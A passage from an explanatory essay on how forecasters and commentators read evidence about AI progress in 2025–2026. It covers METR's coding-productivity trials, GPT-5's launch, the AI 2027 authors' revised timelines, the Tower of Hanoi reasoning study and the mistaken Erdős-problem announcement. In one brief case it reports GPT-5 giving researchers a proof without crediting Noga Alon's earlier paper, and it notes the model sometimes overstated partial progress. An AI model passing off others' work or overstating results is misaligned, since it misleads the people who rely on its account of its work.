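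Litt made the remark about research that later events tested most severely. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on 21 July 2025, Litt called an IMO gold "obviously immensely impressive". He then asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered, "Obviously not." He explained that students spend an average of an hour and a half on an IMO problem, while good research takes months or years. He also listed obstacles such as long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

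The proof came sixteen months later, but Litt's remark could still be true, because it was about what people could clearly foresee in July 2025. A gold medal on five medium problems was not good evidence that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was near. Still, Litt had no grounds for saying "obviously", because he had also written that some or all of the obstacles might be solved soon, or already had been.

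## Results in mid-2025 that disappointed enthusiasts

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models scored zero on the larger versions of some simple puzzles. In July, the same month language models reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people who had waited more than two years for it found it ordinary. Enthusiasts had to decide how much of this bad news to accept, while skeptics were tempted to overstate it.

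### METR's trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and completed 246 of them. For each job, they first forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

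The programmers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made them take 19% longer. Afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, although METR had offered them money for accurate forecasts. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

Earlier studies had found gains, but some counted lines of code or the number of updates, which AI can inflate without more work getting done. METR avoided this by defining each task before randomly assigning whether AI was allowed. Programmers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to, so they could have stopped if they had noticed it slowing them down. The slowdown therefore depended partly on their mistaken belief that they were going faster.

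METR was more confident in its finding about developers' beliefs than in the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which barely excluded zero. METR (2025) described "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust summary than "AI slows down developers", and considered giving it more prominence. Skeptics who quoted the 19% slowdown as a fact about programming in general ignored Becker and colleagues' caution in the paper that their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

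### Sorting the explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell whether the other ten contributed. The 21 include the explanations an enthusiast would be most likely to offer.

| Explanation | What the trial's authors found |
|---|---|
| Unusual codebases | Probably contributed: the projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines, and the programmers knew them well |
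| Unreliable AI | Probably contributed: programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions |
| Little practice | Unclear: those who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | Unclear |
| Old or weak models | Unlikely: most programmers used models that were among the best at the time |

An enthusiast who repeats one of the paper's explanations for the slowdown isn't inventing an excuse, because METR's researchers had no failed forecast to protect when they proposed it. But explaining the slowdown doesn't automatically excuse a forecast that missed it. METR had told the outside experts about the projects and how many of the programmers had used AI tools before, so the experts knew about the unusual codebases and the lack of practice when they predicted a time saving of nearly 40%. The programmers,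 who had also forecast a saving, knew their own code even better than the experts did.

Someone who had predicted that AI would help programmers on average could fairly object that the codebases were atypical, since most programmers don't work on a million lines of code they have known for five years. Lack of practice is a weaker defense. Anyone who says 50 hours with Cursor isn't enough should say, before the next trial, how many hours would be.

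The complaint about old tools was a poor reason to dismiss the result in July 2025, because people had been making confident claims about those same tools. It could also be read as a forecast that better tools would speed up the same programmers on the same projects, which METR could test. Becker and colleagues had made this forecast themselves, writing that if progress continued "we may soon see significant speedup in this setting".

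### The follow-up and the programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, judged the data too unreliable to measure the effect of AI.

In METR's (2026) raw results, the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But the programmers had also started to avoid the half of the trial that required working without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had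 also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the avoidance worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

Holding back jobs that AI would speed up lowers the saving METR measures. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't speed up the other six. AI then saves four hours out of twenty, or 20%. If the programmer keeps two of the four out of the trial, the measured saving is two hours out of sixteen, or 12.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the data, fits this pattern. It estimates a speedup of 12% on jobs where the programmer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

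METR therefore thought that its figures were probably too low, and that programmers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The first paper had already listed the worry that heavy AI users might stay away, so METR didn't invent this explanation afterward. But the explanation isn't enough to justify a particular number. Some people online reported the follow-up as an 18% productivity gain, and Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrected them. The experts' forecasts for early 2025 were still wrong, even if newer tools help programmers more.

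Self-reported gains grew even larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

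By then researchers had better evidence that AI was helping, and also that programmers' speed was an incomplete measure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' output rose by less. An enthusiast looking at coding productivity and a skeptic looking at finished software could therefore both be right about the same firm. With agents, the bottleneck was review, because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back.

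### GPT-5 and the trend

Sam Altman gave conflicting signals before OpenAI launched GPT-5. In July, when he announced the olympiad result, he said he wanted to "set accurate expectations" and did not plan to release a model with gold-medal ability for many months. A commenter who quoted the post on Redwood Research's blog concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. But just before the launch, Altman posted a still from the Star Wars film *Rogue One*, which drew almost six million views. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed*, he also compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD.

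Marcus, in *GPT-5*, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He had predicted in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* that it would be the shiniest model so far but not a critical step toward AI that people can trust, which he thought would need new architectures built around explicit knowledge and models of the world. He disclosed that nearly every word of that earlier piece came from an essay he had written about GPT-4 in December 2022, with the number changed. He was consistent, but his forecast contained little specific to GPT-5 and gave no indication of how much better it would be than GPT-4.

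Other writers went beyond Marcus's verdict on one model and questioned AI progress in general. Wilkins reported in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI* that progress was slowing to a crawl. Newport noted that GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others, and asked in the title of his article, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Marcus collected examples of the change of mood in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, and in September he published a New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*.

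Enthusiasts replied that GPT-5 lay on the existing trend. They often measured the trend by time horizon, METR's estimate of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete about half the time. If time horizon doubles every five and a half months, a model released just under four months after o3, as GPT-5 was, should manage tasks about 1.6 times as long. Someone already using o3 could easily experience that as a small step. People could expect from the name GPT-5 a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

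Only people who had expected the trend to continue can give this reply. Anyone who had expected GPT-5 to be close to AGI was wrong, even if the trend held. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in comparing forecasts for 2025 with results. Forecasters as a group had overshot, but how much any one of them should change their mind depends on what they believed. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take a long time, because they don't think the scores mean much.

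The reply also correctly predicted that the next models would stay on the trend line. By April 2026, the time horizons of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). People who took one disappointing launch as a sign that AI had peaked had read too much into it. Marcus's complaint about the hype holds up better, because it was about what OpenAI had promised.

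### Whether "AGI" is still a useful term

Altman said in the month of the launch that AGI was not a very useful term. In January he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Commenters on Marcus's site saw the new remark as a retreat.

Altman was reasonable to object to the word, since Chollet and Tyler Cowen have used it for quite different things. But he dropped it without saying what he had meant in January or whether he still believed it, so nobody can tell whether his claim failed. Saying so would have been an open revision of his standard. Dropping the word instead comes close to goalpost-moving, even though he didn't replace it with a looser standard.

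The symmetry test is harder to apply because Greg Brockman revived the term when the news was good, claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He and Altman may disagree about the word, so this doesn't prove either of them at fault, but it is a good reason to be wary when a company stops using a term just after a disappointment.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* moved their dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its lead authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move so fast. He answered "sort of no", because Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027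 to 2028.

The team had chosen 2027 as the most likely single year, which is different from the median, the date by which they thought the chance reached 50%. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and every later year less, the most likely year is 2027, but the total reaches 50% only at the end of 2029.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the later changes. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

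| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Forecasts at publication |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion with another researcher. Lifland: errors in the group's model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
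| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Kokotajlo: none in the log. Lifland: the finished model and his own adjustments to it |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |

"Downlift" apparently refers to the slowdown METR had just measured. Lifland and the skeptic Ernest Davis had both commented on drafts of METR's paper, and Lifland counted its result against his own forecast. Every change in the log has a date, and most have a brief reason. Each of Kokotajlo's 2025 changes also has a citation to a public statement, but Lifland's July change does not, so readers may not have learned of it until later.

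Several newspapers then made the changes look bigger than they were. The Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that reporters had compared the year previously given as most likely with a figure from the new model that was closer to a median, and had mistaken Lifland's settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median had actually moved by about two and a half years. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Readers were also always likely to take a scenario with a year in its title as a prediction for that year.

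The group had good reason to move back toward earlier dates in April 2026, because it had measured new models improving faster than expected. A weaker reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. He announced the change, so it wasn't goalpost-moving, but he had relaxed a requirement in the direction of his long-held view because of an impression.

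A critic on Second Thoughts objected to the group's estimate that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group's own figures put AI's speedup of research at only 17% of what it had predicted, and the 65% figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Revenue is fair evidence of demand for AI, but it doesn't make up for the shortfall in research speed, which the scenario's plot depends on.

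*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave median forecasts for when an AI could replace all of a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2070. Less than three months later, the whole group thought an AI able to replace all of a company's *researchers*, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

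METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that by November below 4%, so they said the model was wrong and published their guesses about why.

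The new forecast was announced, dated and explained, but it depends heavily on an uncertain number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The group used other methods too, and most also gave 2027, though one gave mid-2028. By the proportion test, a large change to the forecast was justified if METR's central estimate is right, and a smaller one if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

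*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other people who moved their dates, as well as many who remained skeptical. The AI Futures Project's forecast could be proved wrong by the end of 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down, an exception the group stated in advance. The group is campaigning for such a slowdown. If it succeeds, no one will be able to show whether its date was right.

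### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee, gave skeptics a stronger-sounding claim. The team tested reasoning models on puzzles that it could make larger step by step.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the nine back on top of it. Each added disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. In the river-crossing puzzle, several clients and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no client may be with another client's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had to list every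 move, and a program checked the list.

Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on easy puzzles, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the hardest ones. The Apple team concluded that reasoning models have the same "fundamental limitations" as the others. Marcus took this as confirmation that even reasoning models fail on problems unlike the ones they trained on, a weakness he had been writing about for decades.

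The best-known rebuttal was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its human co-author, Alex Lawsen, thanked the language model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing".

Models can write only so much in one answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes more than 300,000 tokens, far more than the tested models could produce, so even a model that understood the puzzle perfectly would score zero. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they wrote one that worked. This separates knowing the method from carrying it out, but many textbooks contain such programs, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning.

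The second objection is more damaging. The Apple team included puzzles with six or more pairs of clients and agents and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and marked the models as failing them. Those scores don't measure the models' ability, because a model that correctly answered "impossible" would also have scored zero.

Some of the original findings hold despite both objections. Listing the moves for ten discs takes only about 10,000 tokens, so even if a model uses extra tokens to work out the moves first, the token limit explains failures on the tallest towers better than failures on medium ones. Models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Neither objection affects the comparison on easy and medium puzzles, where the models got many answers right.

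But a model's success rate can fall to zero without a fundamental limit on its reasoning. If a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete a five-disc tower without a mistake 97% of the time (0.999³¹), a seven-disc tower 88% of the time and a ten-disc tower 36% of the time. With fifteen discs it will practically never succeed. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, though the model is as accurate on each move as it was with five discs.

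Such an error rate is still a serious weakness in a system that people want to trust with long jobs, and skeptics were right to care about it. Engineers can reduce the rate by having a model check its work or write a program to do the repetitive part. By 2026, models were doing both in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

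## The mistaken Erdős announcement of October 2025

The results of that summer disappointed enthusiasts because AI did less than they had hoped. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrote publicly that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems in mathematics. The model had done the much easier task its users gave it, which was finding papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems.

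The problems came from Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before his death in 1996 and offered money for answers to some of them. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In 2023 he started putting a list of them on a website, using ChatGPT to write the code. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he thought maybe nobody else would use it. Each problem has its own page with a status, usually "open" or "solved".

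### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site and came across problem 339. It concerns sets of whole numbers that can produce every large number by adding a few members together. The square numbers, for example, can do this with at most four. Erdős and a co-author had asked whether such a set still produces a sizable share of all numbers if every sum must use the same number of members, with no repeats. Sawhney thought the question looked too easy to still be open. He recalled in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that in such cases he used to search Google until he found a solution. This time he asked ChatGPT, and it gave him a reference.

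Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who had compared the olympiad result to a moon landing, announced the find on 11 October (12 October in some reports). eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes him as writing that GPT-5 Pro "is superhuman at literature search". He added that it had "solved" problem 339 by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier.

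Sawhney had meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and they had GPT-5 look for solutions to every problem Bloom's site listed as open. Sellke posted that they had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more.

On Friday 17 October, Bubeck posted about the ten problems, using the phrase "found solutions". Marcus writes in *Erdosgate* that about 100,000 people viewed the post. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further, writing that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

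Weil's post changed "listed as open", which described an entry on a website, to "previously unsolved", a claim about what mathematicians know. His reference to decades can't have come from the listings either, because the site was less than three years old. He had apparently assumed that the problems had been unsolved for as long as they had existed.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references he hadn't known about, and that "open" meant only that he personally was unaware of a paper that solved the problem. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on the petard, a bomb that could blow up the person who set it. Weil and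 Bubeck deleted their posts, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

### What "open" meant on Bloom's site

The next month, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), Sawhney and Sellke gave a slightly stronger definition of "open" than Bloom's. They wrote that in practice it roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Sawhney knew that such a search could miss a solution. As a graduate student he had spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that someone had solved it long before, in a paper unhelpfully titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

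Regular users of the site had seen this happen too. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, some because somebody had rediscovered or verified an old proof.

On his FAQ page, Bloom tells visitors not to assume that an "unsolved" problem "is in fact unsolved". By December 2025, the pages for individual problems also had a disclaimer that the open status reflects his current belief. These versions date from after the episode, so they don't prove that a warning was available to Weil at the time. But Weil already had the first post by OpenAI's Bubeck, which publicly described a problem that Bloom listed as open but someone had solved 20 years earlier.

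### What GPT-5 found

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to or screenshot of each problem and told it to search for a solution or partial progress even though the site listed the problem as "open". They found its references generally accurate. It never falsely reported finding a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

Problem 1043 is an example of a published solution that went unnoticed. In 1958 Erdős and two co-authors considered polynomials with leading coefficient 1, and the region of the complex plane where such a polynomial has size at most 1. They asked whether this region must have a shadow no longer than 2 in at least one direction. For the simplest polynomials, such as *z*², the region is a disc of diameter 2, so its shadow has length 2 in every direction.

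In 1961 the mathematician Pommerenke described a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction, so the answer is no. But he mentioned it in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the reviewer for the main database of mathematical papers overlooked it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper he wrote in German. GPT-5 translated and explained that paper so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the argument themselves.

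The paper that settles problem 515 was hard to find for a different reason. It proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question.

For problem 750, GPT-5 also had to add a step. The question is whether a certain kind of network exists in which any *m* points include almost *m*/2 with no links among them. A 1982 paper proves that, for any ε > 0, there is such a network in which any *m* points include at least (1 − ε)*m* that split into two groups, with links only between the groups. GPT-5 noticed that the larger group has at least (1 − ε)*m*/2 points and no links inside it, which partially answers Erdős's question. Sawhney and Sellke call this deduction easy, but an ordinary search engine could not have made it.

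Bubeck's word "superhuman" may be fair for the speed and range of GPT-5's search, but the search was incomplete. In December a Google DeepMind team ran its own mathematics agent on the 700 problems still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent found published solutions to five of them, including problem 333. GPT-5 had presumably looked for a solution to that problem in October and missed it.

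### What the search was worth

Bloom praised the search in the same exchange in which he corrected Weil. He called GPT-5's ability "already useful and impressive enough" without describing it as something else. A few months later he told the New York Times about the German paper: "I never would have found it on my own" (quoted by Metz in *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*).

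According to The Decoder, Terence Tao thought the most immediate use of AI in mathematics was speeding up tedious work such as literature search, rather than attacking the hardest open problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who contributed a chapter to a paper by Bubeck and colleagues, found GPT-5 much better than GPT-4 at locating known results. GPT-5 rarely invented references, and some of the invented ones led him to real papers. In one case it cited a paper he couldn't find, and when he complained, it gave him a highly relevant one but got the authors' names wrong.

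According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and February 2026, most of them through literature search. That is around 25 a month, up from five or six in the period Quanta counted. More people were also using the site, so AI doesn't account for all of the increase.

Finding an old solution saves mathematicians from wasted effort, but it doesn't by itself add a theorem to mathematics. Feng and colleagues point out that many of these solutions had gone unnoticed because they were so simple. For instance, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089, but the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Still, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call the models "just a search engine", because a model had pointed him to a result that let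 him prove something he was stuck on.

### Whether the wording had been clear

Bubeck said that people had misunderstood him. In a longer post, which Marcus quotes, he regretted the "unnecessary confusion" and said he had been excited about tools that help researchers navigate existing knowledge. He wrote that his 11 October remark about "solving" problem 339 had obviously been tongue-in-cheek.

He was right about that remark, since he had called the ability literature search, put "solved" in quotation marks and said how old the solution was. Sellke's wording was also accurate, but readers needed to know how Bloom's site worked to understand it fully.

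Bubeck's post of 17 October is harder to defend. Someone who "finds" a solution may have worked it out or looked it up, and with a famous list of mathematical problems, most readers will assume he worked it out. Marcus wrote that he didn't know anybody who believed Bubeck's explanation. But Bubeck does well on the prior-record test, because six days earlier he had publicly described the first of these finds as a literature search. That makes carelessness more likely than deceit. It doesn't excuse the wording, since few of the 100,000 people who viewed the 17 October post are likely to have remembered the earlier one, and the joke he later explained wasn't in the 17 October post.

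Weil's post was wrong whatever he meant by "found", because a problem with a published solution is not "previously unsolved". His phrase about decades would have misled people even if the solutions had been new. According to The Decoder, Tao has since warned that mathematicians never seriously studied many of the easier Erdős problems, so a problem that has been open for 50 years has not necessarily had 50 years of work.

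Weil's claim was therefore a serious overclaim. It wasn't goalpost-moving, because he withdrew it instead of redefining "unsolved" to fit what GPT-5 had done. He also co-wrote the November paper, which describes the same work as locating "previously published solutions to 10 problems". By then the eleven cases of partial progress had become ten, and one of the ten solutions covered only the second half of a two-part problem.

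### What the error was evidence of

Some skeptics drew conclusions about AI from a mistake people had made. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson wrote that the model had merely "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". Bloomberg marked the column as corrected, but it still contains that sentence.

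Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for published solutions, and it gave them references without presenting the answers as its own. Weil presented the solutions as new.

Language models do sometimes pass off someone else's work as their own, as Olson described. Bubeck and colleagues include a "cautionary tale" from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about their unpublished question on error-correcting codes. After several false arguments, it produced an elegant proof, and they were excited because they had wondered about the question for years. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, although it found his paper when they asked again in a new conversation. Once the paper by Bubeck and colleagues was out, a columnist could have cited this case as an example.

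Olson's larger conclusion, about superintelligence, has a different problem, because it may depend on how Weil phrased a post rather than on what GPT-5 did. If Weil had simply repeated Sellke's words, GPT-5 would have done the same work, but there would have been no blunder to write about.

A false announcement is mainly evidence about the person who makes it. A reader might start by giving a 10% chance that GPT-5 can solve open Erdős problems. She might also think OpenAI would be 90% likely to announce a success if the model could solve them, and 5% likely to announce one by mistake if it could not. Weil's post would then raise her estimate to 67% (0.09 / 0.135). When Bloom shows that the claim is wrong, she should return to about 10%, perhaps slightly lower, since a company with real solutions would probably have announced those instead. But nobody had asked GPT-5 to prove anything new,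 so it had not failed a test of that ability.

She should revise her 5% estimate of the chance of a mistaken announcement. If she raises it to 20%, the next similar announcement will move her probability from 10% to only 33% (0.09 / 0.27). OpenAI lost credibility in this episode and would need to provide better evidence next time.

Marcus mostly drew this kind of conclusion. He compared the episode with OpenAI's 2019 claim that its robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube, which he had also considered misleading, and wrote that people should have vetted such an extraordinary claim closely. He was less fair to the model when he wrote that it had "crawled the web" for solutions, though he admitted to oversimplifying slightly. In *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, Landymore concluded that ChatGPT seemed only to have copied "someone else's homework".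 That description gives the model no credit for recognizing an answer to Erdős's question in a paper that never mentions him. Nusca was more measured, calling GPT-5 definitely a better search engine but not the next Gauss.

Language models soon helped solve Erdős problems, so anyone who had taken the episode as a sign that they never could was wrong. In the November paper, Sawhney and Sellke reported that they had settled problem 848 using a new idea from GPT-5 and suggestions from commenters on Bloom's site. In January 2026, a later model solved an open Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

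### Why nobody caught it first

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied at the mathematical olympiad three months earlier, and both wanted to be first to show that AI could do research. Weil led OpenAI's work on science, so he was looking for news like ten solved problems. Competition also helps explain how quickly the mockery came. Hassabis and LeCun both worked for rivals, and neither explained what the mistake was, though Bloom did.

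The claim also lost detail as it moved away from the people who had done the work. Sawhney and Sellke knew what they had asked GPT-5 for. Weil was summarizing their result for a wide audience, on a platform where nobody had to review his post first. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the AI company Hyperbolic Labs, responded by calling for better peer review of claims that AI has made discoveries. In this case, Weil could have caught the error informally by asking Sellke, who worked at the same company, or by emailing Bloom.

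Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people with nothing to sell have made similar mistakes. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 on Bloom's site. He and his friend Liam Price had obtained it from a language model, and he believed it was the first time a model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto's mistake was more understandable than Weil's, because he had a proof from the model and thought it was new. He admitted that he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

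The DeepMind team came close to a similar mistake. At one stage it counted nine solutions as new and produced by AI alone, but it reduced the count to five after searching the literature and privately consulting outside experts. Feng and colleagues write that the slowest step was checking whether a solution already existed and whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

After October, Bloom, Tao and others began using language models to search for published solutions. When a model found none, they posted that on the problem's page. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that the problem is probably still open. It isn't conclusive, because a model can miss a paper, as GPT-5 apparently did with problem 333. Lean can't rule out an earlier solution either, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it has been published.

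## AI proofs of open problems, January to mid-November 2026

After the mistaken announcement of October 2025, people often said that an AI solution to an Erdős problem had probably been published already. In January 2026 that was still a good guess. By September, when OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians were arguing about who deserved credit and whether the proof answered the question they had in mind.

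### The first Erdős problems solved by AI

On 4 January, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Ten days earlier, they had learned that an old paper already solved problem 333. Quanta Magazine reports that this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Another AI tool, Aristotle, verified the logic. Tao called the result a milestone, but noted in the same post that the model had needed feedback on a first attempt and that mathematicians had already proved similar results by similar methods.

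In another January post, Tao described a trade-off across the solved problems. When AI worked alone, its solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. In the most difficult papers, people had done most of the mathematics and used AI for code, pictures or references.

Google DeepMind's study of the 700 problems listed as open in December 2025 gives the fullest count of failures from this period.

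| What became of the 700 problems | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent's own checker passed no answer | 488 |
| Too ambiguous to mark | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 |

Feng and colleagues emphasized these figures on Tao's advice. They thought none of the five new solutions was worth a research paper. The agent's answer to problem 397, a rediscovery, closely matched a question from China's selection test for the 2012 olympiad. The agent also solved problem 75 as Bloom had accurately copied it from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then noticed that Erdős had misstated his own question.

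*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the 13 useful answers out of 700 problems as a success rate, because most of the 13 came from the literature and nobody had established how many of the 700 were really open. The count of new solutions was also provisional, and *Quanta* later reported four new solutions and nine old ones.

The main objection in January was therefore that AI was solving easy problems that experts had neglected. Feng and colleagues agreed, writing that the right expert could easily have solved any of the open questions they answered. The evidence supported this objection, which implied that AI would do much worse on problems the right experts had already tried.

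### First Proof

In February, eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof, with answers that a literature search would not find. The test was ten lemmas, minor theorems that lead to a larger one, from their own unpublished work. They had proved all ten but released none of the proofs, and they gave anyone who wanted to try about a week to prove them.

OpenAI at first thought six of its ten attempts were likely to be right. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew one of them and stood by at least five. It also said that OpenAI's staff had suggested strategies to retry, passed on comments from experts and sometimes picked the best of several attempts, and that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The announcement was much better than Kevin Weil's in October. Google DeepMind's agent seemed to get six right, though experts disagreed about one.

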